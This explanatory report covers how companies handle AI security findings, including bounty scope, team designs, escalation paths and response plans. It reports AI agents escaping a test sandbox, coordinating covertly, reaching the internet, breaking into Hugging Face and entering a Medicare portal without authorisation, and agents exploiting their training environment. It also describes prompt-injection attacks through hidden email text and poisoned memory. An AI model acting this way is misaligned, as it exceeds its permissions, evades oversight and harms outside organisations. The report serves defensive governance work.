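Suppliers exclude much of what researchers send them for practical reasons. One is that they can't promise a complete fix. At a conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Another is that paying for every new wording of a known attack would reward researchers for demonstrating something the supplier already knows. Microsoft's Copilot bounty typically pays nothing for types of weakness that the company is already investigating broad ways to mitigate. Anthropic warns that it will probably close reports about bypassing the permission step in Claude Code, its coding agent, as duplicates if a larger repair already under way will fix the weakness.

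Bounty programs normally pay the first person to report a flaw, so they need a way to identify duplicate reports. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that this is hard for jailbreaks, and that jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, so their effect on other people is difficult to assess. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. If the cause is a model's inability to separate instructions from data, that rule could in principle cover nearly every reported prompt injection.

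Triage staff also have limited time. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google had warned about the trend in March, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). The pause did not affect Google's separate AI bounty, but it shows how a flood of weak reports can close the route for good ones. Requiring a working attack, as Anthropic does, is a reasonable defence.

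Suppliers also point to user consent. Claude Code has a mode that lets it edit files without asking each time, and other programs may then run those files. Anthropic considers the user who turned the mode on responsible for the result. That seems fair if the user understood the consequences. The argument is weaker for the email assistant, because a user who asks for a summary has not agreed to let the assistant follow instructions hidden in white text on a white background.

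The main argument against a narrow scope is that attackers combine weaknesses. To leak private data, Rehberger's attack needed both a model that would follow hidden instructions and a network setting that let data out. A model team could call the first a known limitation, and a product team could call the second a documented feature. The security company Varonis found a chain of weaknesses in Microsoft Copilot. One step used a web page to plant instructions in the assistant's permanent memory, where they would survive a password change. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft learned of the chain in December 2025 and later addressed it.

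Microsoft rates a Windows flaw at the higher class when an attacker can do more serious damage by combining it with behaviour Microsoft intended. A company could apply this sensible rule to AI by rating what the whole attack achieves, even if each part is unremarkable.

GitHub's rules come close to this. It does not pay researchers just for influencing Copilot's output, but it may pay if the attack exposes data across customers or causes an unauthorised action. On balance, an attack's effect seems a better basis for scope than the name of the technique. However, researchers must build a complete attack before the company will take an interest, and a researcher who finds only the first half may give up or publish it. Companies could keep partial findings on file without paying for them, so that the next triager can see when two of them can be combined.

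### Telling everyone who is affected

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a weakness privately and agreeing when to publish it, to give the supplier time to act. This is harder when one attack works against several suppliers, as Guan's did. The Next Web found that none of the three companies had published a security advisory or requested a CVE number. Customers still using an older version of the affected tools would get no warning from their vulnerability scanners, and their security teams would have no public entry to track.

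A CVE number doesn't always help much. The entry for the Microsoft 365 Copilot weakness lists no affected versions, perhaps because Microsoft runs the service and customers don't install numbered copies. A customer's security team can still learn from the entry that the attack exists and look for signs of it in their own mail.

*Securing AI*, an early study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, anticipated partial patches and a shift of responsibility from suppliers to users. It therefore recommended addressing disclosures to users and their security teams as well as to suppliers. It also recommended that disclosures emphasise mitigations more than patches. The study judged attacks on machine learning to be brittle and of limited practical use at the time, which is much less true of attacks on an agent that holds access keys. The advice about users still holds, because a customer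 who learned of Guan's attack could have taken away the agent's keys without waiting for anyone to retrain a model.

Researchers who want to warn several suppliers can contact each one or ask a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center for help. Their freedom to do so can also depend on whether the finding is labelled a security flaw or a jailbreak. In its security policy, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. But participants in its jailbreak programme may not disclose jailbreaks outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, so they would apparently need permission before warning a competitor whose model had the same weakness. Secrecy is easier to justify for jailbreaks, since a published one could help someone obtain dangerous biological information, but the competitor's users may remain exposed in the meantime.

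The company with the email assistant is in the middle of such a chain, because it receives the researcher's report and rents its model from a supplier. It should pass the finding to the supplier with the model version, the hostile message and the measured success rate. The supplier will apply its own rules and may close the report as ordinary model behaviour. If it does, the assistant would still be forwarding contracts, so the company needs to keep its own finding open under its own owner.

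## How can security and machine learning teams divide the work?

Companies have five main ways to divide the work, and large companies tend to combine several. A central security team can own every finding, or the teams that build products and models can own the findings in their own work. A company can also place security specialists inside its machine learning teams, set up an AI red team to find weaknesses by attacking the company's AI systems, or form a council of senior people from across the business.

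| Design | Finds | Fixes | Verifies | Can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central security team owns all findings | Security team, outside researchers | Security team if it runs the safeguard, otherwise the builders at its request | Security team | Security team, if it has a veto |
| Builders own their findings | Builders | Builders | Builders | The product's own manager |
| Specialists inside machine learning teams | Specialist and teammates | Machine learning team | Often the same specialist | The team's manager; the specialist can object |
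| Dedicated AI red team | Red team | Product, engineering and research teams | Red team, if it has time to return | Only those whom the release rules name |
| Cross-company council | Others report to it | Teams it chooses | Others, who bring it evidence | The council, or the executives on it |

Direct comparisons of these designs are hard to find, so the arguments for and against each rest mostly on who controls what, companies' own accounts, and older experience in banking.

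### What each design does well and badly

A central team puts every report into one queue, where people who assess such reports all day rate its severity. They are well placed to notice that the calendar assistant has the same weakness as the email assistant. But the team owns findings that it can't fix, because other teams control the model and the product. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (Eken, Pallewatta and colleagues, 2024), a review of the literature on running machine learning systems, notes that monitoring a model takes skills that IT operations staff typically lack, and that preparing new data to retrain one takes software engineers, operations staff, data engineers and data scientists. A security analyst who owns the email finding will therefore spend much of their time asking other people to do the work.

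If the builders own their findings, they can fix them quickly because they don't have to explain the product to anyone. A product engineer who hears about the leak on Monday might add a confirmation step to the assistant by Wednesday. However, the same manager is responsible for both the launch date and the finding, and is probably under more pressure about the date. Builders may also fix the problem only in their own product and leave the same leak in the calendar assistant. This arrangement also depends on builders knowing about attacks on models, which nearly half the participants in the 2023 interviews had never heard of.

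A security specialist who sits with the machine learning team can raise problems at the design stage, when they are probably easiest to fix, for example by asking why an AI assistant needs to email outside addresses at all. Over time, though, the specialist may come to see things as the rest of the team does. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, summarises a similar criticism from banking, that oversight staff who work too closely with the people seeking profits can adopt their attitude to risk. If the specialist's performance review is written by the manager whose launch they might delay, they will still give advice, but the company shouldn't count on them to object.

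Members of a dedicated red team have no launch to protect, and they get a lot of practice inventing attacks. But someone else must act on their report, and they may have moved on to another product by the time a fix is ready to test.

A council can settle questions that no single team can, such as whether every assistant that sends mail must ask for confirmation first. But it is a poor owner for an individual finding, because it may meet only monthly or quarterly and none of its members will write the fix. There is a good chance that nobody will follow up on a finding assigned to the council as a whole.

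### How Microsoft combines the designs

Microsoft uses elements of all five. Its Security Response Center receives outside reports, and its AI Red Team works separately from the company's general red team. Yonatan Zunger, then the company's vice president for AI safety and security, explained in *Microsoft's Yonatan Zunger on Red Teaming Generative AI* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, that automated tests cover known problems. The red team takes systems that are high-risk or so new that nobody has built tests for what might go wrong.

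The red team's reports look like those of ordinary security testers. The main difference is that the team sometimes can describe a weakness and how to reproduce it but doesn't know how to fix it. Engineering and research staff then work with the product team to develop a fix, ideally one that other products can also use.

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), product teams assess and reduce the risks of what they build, and assessment teams review the evidence before release. "Champions" inside the product groups help colleagues apply the company's rules. A Responsible AI Council of vice presidents from all parts of the business holds quarterly oversight meetings.

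One of the report's case studies covers Copilot Cowork, a product much like the email assistant. It is an agent that can send email and schedule meetings for its user, and it received a special review because it can act on its own. The review team worked with the AI Red Team to identify the main risks, including prompt injection. The product team then ran its own evaluations and added safeguards. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to attack, but the case study doesn't include attack success rates, so outsiders can't tell how often a hidden instruction still works.

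Cowork needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. A tester should probably concentrate on that exception, since a request such as "deal with this morning's mail" might count as permission.

Microsoft's red team can't test everything. It carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, while the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. That is roughly one operation for every 25 reviews, though the periods differ and one operation may cover several products. Most releases therefore depend on the product team's own tests, other central tests and the reviewers. Employees answer a short set of factual questions about each product, and an automated system uses the answers to route it to the requirements that apply. A team that misunderstood a question could get too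 light a review. Microsoft says it has added quality controls to this process.

Security has its own chain of command at Microsoft. In 2024, the company set up a Cybersecurity Governance Council after a federal review board severely criticised its security. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Microsoft also named 13 deputy chief information security officers, each responsible for an area such as gaming, AI or the Azure cloud service. By November 2025, the council had three more deputy functions, covering European regulation, internal operations, and partners and suppliers, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). SecurityWeek quotes an explanation that it is "just not humanly possible" for one security chief to cover the whole company.

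Some of the deputies also run the engineering they oversee. At the time of a 2025 interview published by Microsoft, Igor Sakhnov was both head of engineering for the company's identity systems and deputy security chief for identity. Mark Russinovich was chief technology officer and deputy security chief for Azure. Such a deputy can get things fixed, which security staff often can't, but must both judge the risk and ship products. Zunger, the deputy for AI, was closer to an independent check, with a team that vetted the company's generative AI software before release.

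The results of all this are harder to judge. Microsoft reports that its engineers' attitudes to security improved by nine points from early 2024 to late 2025, and that the equivalent of 35,000 full-time engineers work on security. These figures measure attitudes and effort, but the share of the red team's findings that product teams fixed and the number of launches that reviewers stopped would be more useful.

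### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies use the three lines model to divide responsibility for risk. The people who build and sell a product manage its risks. A separate group, typically risk and compliance staff, helps them, sets rules and challenges their decisions. Internal audit checks the work of both groups and reports directly to the board, so the board does not depend entirely on what executives choose to tell it.

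In a 2022 paper, Schuett suggests who would fill these roles at an AI company. Responsibility for managing risk would start with the manager of a single product or research project and rise to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting this responsibility among top executives, because that can dilute it. Risk, legal and compliance staff would challenge how these managers handle risk. Schuett would mostly keep safety and ethics teams out of that second role, because they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. At Microsoft, by contrast, the Office of Responsible AI oversees the reviews of sensitive products.

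For the email assistant, the product manager would own the leak. The security team would set the test that the assistant must pass and ask whether it needs to send mail outside the company. An internal auditor, who would not need to know how to write a hostile email, might check ten closed findings to see whether someone other than the builder retested each one and whether an authorised manager signed for any remaining risk.

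A team can change roles without noticing. Schuett points out that legal staff are challengers if they only advise, but builders if they are responsible for ensuring compliance. By the same logic, a security team that builds and runs the email filter is a builder of that filter, and someone else should challenge that part of its work.

Critics of the model, most of them writing about finance, say that builders have often had stronger incentives to make money than to reduce risk. They add that challengers may lack the skill to question the builders, and may not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them. They also object that the extra layers take time and money, and can create a false sense of security because each group relies on the others. The complaint about skills seems especially serious for AI, since few compliance officers could tell whether 20 failed attacks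 are good evidence that a fix works. Schuett thinks these criticisms are reasons to implement the model well, not to reject it.

There is too little evidence to settle the argument. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He describes the case for using it in AI companies as largely theoretical. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey at 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, though perceived risk may differ from actual risk.

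Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, adds that audit creates friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if individual auditors can recognise bad practice. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would arrive after about three releases. This delay matters less if auditors concentrate on release gates and escalation paths, which change slowly. In the researchers' comparison, audits of these are cheaper than audits of a model's behaviour and stay valid for longer. They found little evidence that the leading AI developers currently get this kind of company-wide check.

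### Eight roles in SecMLOps

The three lines model doesn't specify how the builders divide the work among themselves. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed scheme that divides the security work among eight roles. The scheme is named after machine learning operations (MLOps), the work of putting models into use and keeping them running. The last column of the table below applies it to the email assistant.

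| Role | Security work in the scheme | For the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Business stakeholder | Sets security policy and oversees it | Rules that contracts may not leave without the user's consent |
| Solution architect | Designs security in and analyses threats | Decides whether the assistant may email outside addresses |
| Data scientist | Makes the model resistant to attack | Tunes it to ignore instructions inside emails |
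| Data engineer | Protects data on its way to the model | Controls which messages and files the model can read |
| Software engineer | Writes secure code | Builds the confirmation step |
| DevOps engineer | Secures automated releases and monitoring | Makes every new version pass the attack tests |
| MLOps engineer | Coordinates the technical roles and deploys models | Brings in the supplier's newer model |
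| SecMLOps engineer | Tests security and leads the response to attacks | Retests the leak and investigates any theft |

The scheme is a useful checklist, particularly for companies that have overlooked the data engineer, but it is less useful for deciding who is accountable. The researchers apply it to a system that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars, and their summary lists seven pieces of security work, each with two or three "primary roles". The SecMLOps engineer appears in six of the seven. In the summary, the solution architect and the SecMLOps engineer share the job of listing what needs protection, but in the text the architect shares it with the business stakeholder. If a real company's documents had that discrepancy, neither the engineer nor the stakeholder might help the architect.

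The SecMLOps engineer also leads the assessment and integration of new security measures, so the same person may check their own work. None of the eight role descriptions includes the power to stop a release.

Zhang and colleagues tested their technical defences under one common attack and found that they cut the detector's average miss rate from 35.6% to 14.9%. When there was no attack, the defences raised it from 9.9% to 11.4%. The researchers also describe how people in different roles worked together on the pedestrian system. In one discussion, the data scientist demonstrated an attack, and the team then prioritised training the model to resist it. But the researchers did not compare their way of dividing the work with any other, so we can't tell from their experiments whether eight roles work better than three. They acknowledge that small teams may have to merge roles, which could weaken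 the separation between people who should check each other.

### A responsibility matrix for the email assistant

A responsibility matrix is a table of tasks and the people responsible for them. The most useful kind separates the people who do a task from the one person accountable for the result, who may do none of the work. The company with the email assistant could use a matrix like this, with a real name beside each job title.

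| Task | One accountable person | Who does the work | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage the report | Head of vulnerability response | Security analysts | The finding has a severity rating and an owner |
| See the finding through to closure | Product manager, as finding owner | Product manager | Every task below has a recorded result |
| Restrict outgoing mail | Lead engineer for the assistant | Product engineers | The assistant asks before emailing outside addresses |
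| Filter hostile messages | Head of the platform team | Platform engineers | The filter screens everything the assistant reads |
| Improve the model's resistance | Head of machine learning | Machine learning engineers and the supplier | The supplier has the report, and the team has tested any newer model |
| Verify the safeguards | Head of the red team | Testers who built none of them | New attacks have a measured success rate |
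| Watch for attacks and switch the assistant off | Head of security operations | Security operations analysts | Someone has done it successfully in a drill |
| Accept the remaining risk | Executive in charge of the product | The executive, using the red team's figures | There is a signed decision with a review date |
| Check that all this happened | Head of internal audit | Internal auditors | The board has the results |

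Accountability should match what a person can change. The head of machine learning can't promise that an outside supplier's model will resist hidden instructions, but can promise to report the weakness to the supplier and test the next version.

Suppose the company instead makes both security operations and the platform team responsible for watching for attacks. The platform team records every message the assistant sends and assumes security operations reads the records. Security operations waits for an alert and assumes the platform team has set one up. A contract can then leave the company every day without anyone noticing. In the 2025 interview, Zunger described a similar failure in which the security team says a problem sounds like privacy, the privacy team says it sounds like security, and nobody fixes it.

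Teams can share a task if someone regularly checks their progress. Microsoft announced in *Security above all else* (2024) that engineering teams and the deputy security chiefs would be "collectively responsible" for managing risks. Senior executives were to review progress every week, which would give them a regular chance to notice if each side was leaving the work to the other. A company without such a review would do better to make one person responsible and let that person ask for help.

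Letting the people who built a safeguard verify it can also make the risk look smaller than it is, as a few more invented numbers show. Without a filter, the assistant leaks 4% of the time, as before. The platform team tests its new filter on the 200 hostile messages it used to design it, and 25 get through. If those are as likely to cause a leak as any others, the leak rate falls to 0.5% per message, and the executive accepts a 9.5% chance of a leak from 20 messages. The red team then writes 200 new messages, knowing roughly how the filter works, and 60 get through. On the same assumption, the leak rate is 1.2%, and the chance of a leak from 20 messages is about 21%. The risk the executive accepted was less than half the real one, even though nobody lied.

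Builders should still run their own tests, because waiting for the red team to find every mistake would be slow. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes RAMPART, a tool that turns a red team's findings into tests that can run again whenever a system changes. These tests are good for catching an old weakness that returns with a new model. They won't show how the assistant handles an attack nobody has tried yet, so the red team needs to come back from time to time.

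A small company can't assign a different person to each of the nine tasks. The product manager might also triage reports, and the engineer who restricts outgoing mail might also write the filter. If the company can keep only two tasks separate, they should probably be building the safeguards and verifying them. Two engineers on different products can spend a day attacking each other's work, or the company can hire an outside tester. Microsoft has its own red team and still worked with ten outside firms with general AI risk and red-teaming expertise.

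## Why do findings stall, and how are they escalated?

Much of the delay in handling an AI security finding can come before repair starts, while teams work out who should act and how urgently. A finding can also stall later, when a team closes the report after only a partial repair. In both cases, the company needs an escalation path, an agreed route for taking an unresolved finding or dispute to someone with the power to decide.

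A July 2026 incident at OpenAI provides unusually detailed evidence of such delays. The company's models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI describes earlier warnings that did not lead it to stop the tests for good. No outsider attacked the models, so this was not a typical AI security finding, but the warnings stalled for many of the same reasons.

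### Reports that nobody takes on

When a report has no named owner, everyone who reads it can assume that someone else is dealing with it. On 26 May an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a shared software service as a message board with other agents, and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to the same service, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after the service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

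Nobody seems to have had the job of putting these observations together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The simplest remedy is a rule that whoever receives a report owns it until another named person accepts it. A company that dissolves a team should also reassign each of the team's open findings to a named person. OpenAI, for example, broke up its Preparedness team in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, though that doesn't mean it lost track of any findings.

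Repeated reassignment can delay a repair as much as having no owner. Suppose a report about the email assistant must pass through four teams before repair starts. Each team takes a week and returns 30% of cases for more information, which adds another week (these figures are invented). A returned case has the same 30% chance of being returned again, so each team takes 1/0.7 weeks on average and all four take 4/0.7, or about 5.7 weeks. About 24% of cases (0.7^4) pass without a return, and about one in eight takes eight weeks or more.

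Better reports would shorten the wait, but requiring fewer teams to see them before repair starts would shorten it more. If the teams returned only 10% of cases, the average wait would fall by about nine days. If only two teams had to see the report first, it would fall by 20 days, even with the 30% return rate. The other two could do their part during the repair.

Attackers can keep trying while a finding waits for repair. If 20 hostile messages arrive each week, the assistant will have read about 114 of them before the average repair begins. If each message has an independent 4% chance of causing a leak, there is a 99% chance that at least one has worked. A filter that cut the leak rate to 0.5% on the first day would lower that chance to about 44%. The first owner should therefore be able to add a temporary safeguard before anyone decides who will make the permanent repair.

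A company can also limit how often a report changes hands. Tenable's report about Copilot Chat took four weeks to reach the right company. Within a single company, a second attempt to reassign a report could automatically send it to a manager, who must choose an owner that day. The manager will sometimes choose the wrong person, but that person can ask for help while remaining responsible.

### Teams that disagree about the evidence

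Two teams can agree on what happened and still disagree on how urgent it is, because they measure different things. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new AI laws, covers risks of severe harm, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in one incident. Its tiers for cyber risk measure how much a model could help an attacker. A leaked contract would not meet any of those tiers, but a security analyst might rate the leak High.

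Findings can stall when the security team's rating sets a two-week deadline but the people who must do the work set their priorities by a different scale. Both scales are reasonable for their purposes. Companies seldom publish such disputes, so it is hard to know how often the mismatch delays repairs. A sensible remedy is to base all deadlines on what could happen to the people affected, and to apply the higher rating until someone settles the dispute. Some teams would exaggerate their ratings to get attention, so the person who settles disputes should also be able to lower ratings.

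Demands for a reproducible exploit cause a different kind of delay, as Aonan Guan found with GitHub. If an exploit causes a leak in 4% of attempts, the triager needs 74 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A company can ask reporters for the model version and the number of attempts and successes, then have a program repeat the attack 74 times. The triager can't repeat attacks by hand for hundreds of weak reports, so it's fair to ask for logs first. But if the logs look credible and the possible damage is serious, the company should assign an owner while the tests run, because waiting for proof would leave the assistant exposed to an attack someone has already recorded.

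### Repairs that only look finished

Machine learning teams often prefer to fix a weakness in the next round of training, which may well produce a better repair than a filter. The wait can be long, though. If major models come out every 110 days, as in the estimate Gomez and colleagues cite, and the team stops accepting new training data 30 days before release, a finding that arrives at a random moment will wait 85 days on average. It waits 55 days for the next cut-off and another 30 for the release. (The 30-day cut-off is invented.)

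More training can also make the problem worse. Axios reports that during one OpenAI training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their environment when the tools they were supposed to use didn't work. Some received rewards after doing so. The internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. A promise that the next model will behave better is therefore not enough reason to leave a finding unfixed.

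OpenAI now plans to set severity thresholds for deciding whether to contain bad behaviour immediately, correct it during training or correct it before the next run. Other companies could set similar thresholds for attacks on their products. If a fix has to wait for training, the finding would then need a temporary safeguard, an owner for it and a date for reconsidering the decision to wait.

A related mistake is treating a filter as a full repair, and the same incident shows how quickly that can fail. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI took the compromised service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes the agents were known to have used. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown weakness in the same service. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside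 its own network on 19 July.

The engineers did useful work in those two days, but they closed particular routes without removing the agents' tendency to look for others. A tracking system needs a "mitigated" status for such cases, separate from "fixed", that keeps the finding open until someone with authority accepts the remaining risk. Testers should also look for other routes to the same outcome before anything is restarted. This would delay the restart and might miss a weakness as obscure as this one, but the agents found it in only about a day.

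Finally, a team may close a finding after testing one model and never repeat the test on the next. The company with the email assistant might switch to a newer model for better summaries and bring back a leak it fixed in the spring. OpenAI's framework lists an updated model as a possible trigger for lighter tests, and says OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the risk reports on its most capable models. Those reports concern severe risks from the model as a whole, so customers can't rely on them to catch a leak in their own products.

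They can rerun the original attack on each new version themselves, again with 74 attempts. The finding's record should name who runs this test, because the finding's first owner may have changed jobs by then.

### How long repairs take

Good data on repair times for AI findings are hard to find, so most of the evidence is dates from individual cases. At OpenAI, 40 days passed between the internal team's observation in May and the day the company took the shared service offline, including eight days after the monitoring alert. Once responders recognised an administrator-level compromise, they took the service offline the same day and added more safeguards the next day. Recognising the problem took far longer than the engineering work, although that work was incomplete.

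This was one serious incident at a company with many engineers, so it doesn't show how long a typical AI finding stays open. It is consistent with Tenable's long search for the right recipient. Companies could produce much better evidence by recording four dates for each finding: when the report arrived, when someone accepted ownership, when the first safeguard went live and when an independent tester confirmed the repair. A single average from report to closure wouldn't show which stages took the most time.

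AI tools are also increasing the number of findings. OpenAI is using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of records for past misbehaviour by its agents, which costs more than $500,000 a day. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents by October 2026. Each of those organisations then had to do its own investigation. Invalid AI-generated reports add more work, as they did at Google's open-source bounty.

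An increase in findings can easily overwhelm a team. Suppose a team can fix ten findings a week and receives eight. If a new tool triples the number it receives to 24, the backlog grows by 14 a week. After ten weeks, 140 findings are waiting, and a new one will wait 14 weeks if the team takes them in order. AI can write fixes too, but someone still has to check that they work and don't break the product.

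Delay is also becoming more dangerous. Axios reports that on 19 July OpenAI's agents used a recently disclosed flaw in Linux, the operating system beneath their test environment, to break into more of the company's own infrastructure. Companies used to have some time after a flaw was published before many attackers could use it. They may have much less if an AI agent can read the disclosure and try out the flaw.

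A team with a growing backlog should probably group findings by cause first. If 40 of the 140 findings depend on assistants being able to email outside addresses, one confirmation step could reduce the risk of all 40. The team would still have to test that step in each product.

### A working escalation path

An escalation path works best if its rules force a decision without anyone having to complain. An engineer may be reluctant to tell a vice president that another team is slow, but a missed deadline can trigger the message automatically. The company with the email assistant could start with rules like these.

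| Trigger | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A report has no owner | One working day | Head of vulnerability response names one |
| A team tries to reassign it for a second time | Same working day | Head of vulnerability response chooses, after hearing both teams |
| Teams disagree on severity | Two working days | Chief information security officer; the higher rating applies meanwhile |
| The owner misses a repair deadline | One working day | Executive in charge of the product adds staff, restricts the feature or accepts the risk |
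| Someone may be exploiting the weakness now | 30 minutes | Security operations lead on duty can switch the feature off |
| The incident may affect another organisation | 24 hours | Incident lead contacts it, even if some facts are missing |

The deadlines are suggestions, and a small company might need longer ones. The column showing who decides matters more, because different people rate the severity and accept the risk. This stops the executive in charge of the product from rating a serious leak as trivial to protect a launch. The executive can still decide that the assistant's value justifies the risk, but must do so openly, using someone else's severity rating.

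In an emergency, the person who first sees strong evidence should be able to act without finding an executive. For the email assistant, this could mean turning off outgoing mail while leaving summaries available. That would be less disruptive than shutting down the whole assistant, so the decision would be easier to make in the middle of the night. The company needs to build that switch in advance and practise using it.

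Restarting the feature deserves more caution than stopping it, because a mistaken shutdown interrupts service for a few hours, while a mistaken restart can let the attack continue when everyone thinks it is over. The duty lead could therefore be allowed to stop the feature alone but need the executive and an independent tester to agree before restoring it.

OpenAI adopted a strict version of the emergency rule after the Hugging Face incident. Its monitoring system checks the tools its models use and their written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. OpenAI says the system pages the safety, security and research teams together for the most serious alerts. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This applies to all reinforcement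 learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

In June, the evaluation continued because responders did not think they had to stop it. Under the new rule, responders who are unsure have to pause. That will interrupt some harmless research, but a dangerous test can no longer run for weeks while teams argue about it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

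This process has gaps because the clock starts only when the monitor flags something, and a written instruction to pause still depends on a person following it. In its technical report, OpenAI said it was building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered the page. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect its goals, a risk OpenAI acknowledges. A monitor that reads this reasoning could therefore miss some of the behaviour the company most wants to find.

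### OpenAI's two response plans

OpenAI has separate plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. Under the AI Safety Incident Response Plan, staff first decide whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams then investigate the incident's cause and extent, contain it and consider whether they must report it to anyone outside the company. The first warning may come from sources such as automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. OpenAI's framework says only that the Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan may cover some reportable cybersecurity incidents.

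It is hard to decide which plan applies when a model's behaviour causes a break-in. Suppose hidden instructions make an email assistant steal contracts. A security analyst would see data theft by an attacker. A safety researcher would see a model that ignored its user's wishes, and might want to know whether it does so in other settings. If each team assumes the other's plan applies, both may do some useful work without either telling the affected customers.

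The Hugging Face incident was even harder because there was no outside attacker. A security responder who traced strange network traffic to an authorised test could reasonably conclude that there was no intruder. A safety researcher who saw agents exchanging notes might not realise that the agents could use the same service to reach another company. OpenAI later concluded that such behaviour does not always fit neatly into traditional safety or security categories.

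How a company categorizes a finding can also affect whether it reports the finding externally. The Hugging Face hack did not fall under the reporting duty in California's AI law, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A company that took the lack of a legal duty to mean low severity would have badly misjudged that incident.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was still developing rules for misaligned behaviour (actions its staff did not intend), which it will add to the AI safety plan. The rules will define which behaviours require escalation, including attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents. They will also specify which security, safety and other teams must take part in a response, and who can pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

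Keeping two plans is defensible, since a stolen password and a model that deceives its testers need different experts. The plans could share a reporting desk and an incident lead, who calls in both groups of experts whenever a model has gained access it shouldn't have and releases one if it isn't needed. The decision about which plan formally applies can wait until someone has contained the incident.

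### How staff can raise concerns

Employees may notice a problem before any monitor detects it, as OpenAI's internal team did in May. OpenAI counts escalation by employees among the ways it detects AI safety incidents. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks from models, any employee could report a suspected violation of the framework through the company's policy on raising concerns. Employees could also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the recommendations made by the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews those results.

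The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report suspected breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promised protection from retaliation and a route to the board for reports about the officer's own conduct. Without that route, the officer could decide whether to investigate a complaint against themselves.

These channels are mainly for people who think the company has broken its own policy. An engineer who thinks a filter is weak may disagree with a technical judgment without having seen any breach. An anonymous report would also make it hard for responders to ask which model the engineer tested. Companies therefore need an ordinary route for technical objections that gives the objector a named contact and a written answer by a set date. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the engineer should be able to take the objection to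 someone outside the team that wrote the answer. Legal protection for whistleblowers matters when those internal routes fail.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a website with statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it in September. The model was in training and evaluation, and its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). OpenAI did not intend to release the model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The company says it has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

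Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament help show who knew about the breach and when. The table draws mainly on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The dates 15 September, for the report to the signals directorate, and 22 September come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post citing the Guardian.

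| Date in eastern Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5am | The model enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email |
| 14 September | The agency's chief information security officer alerts other technology executives |
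| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

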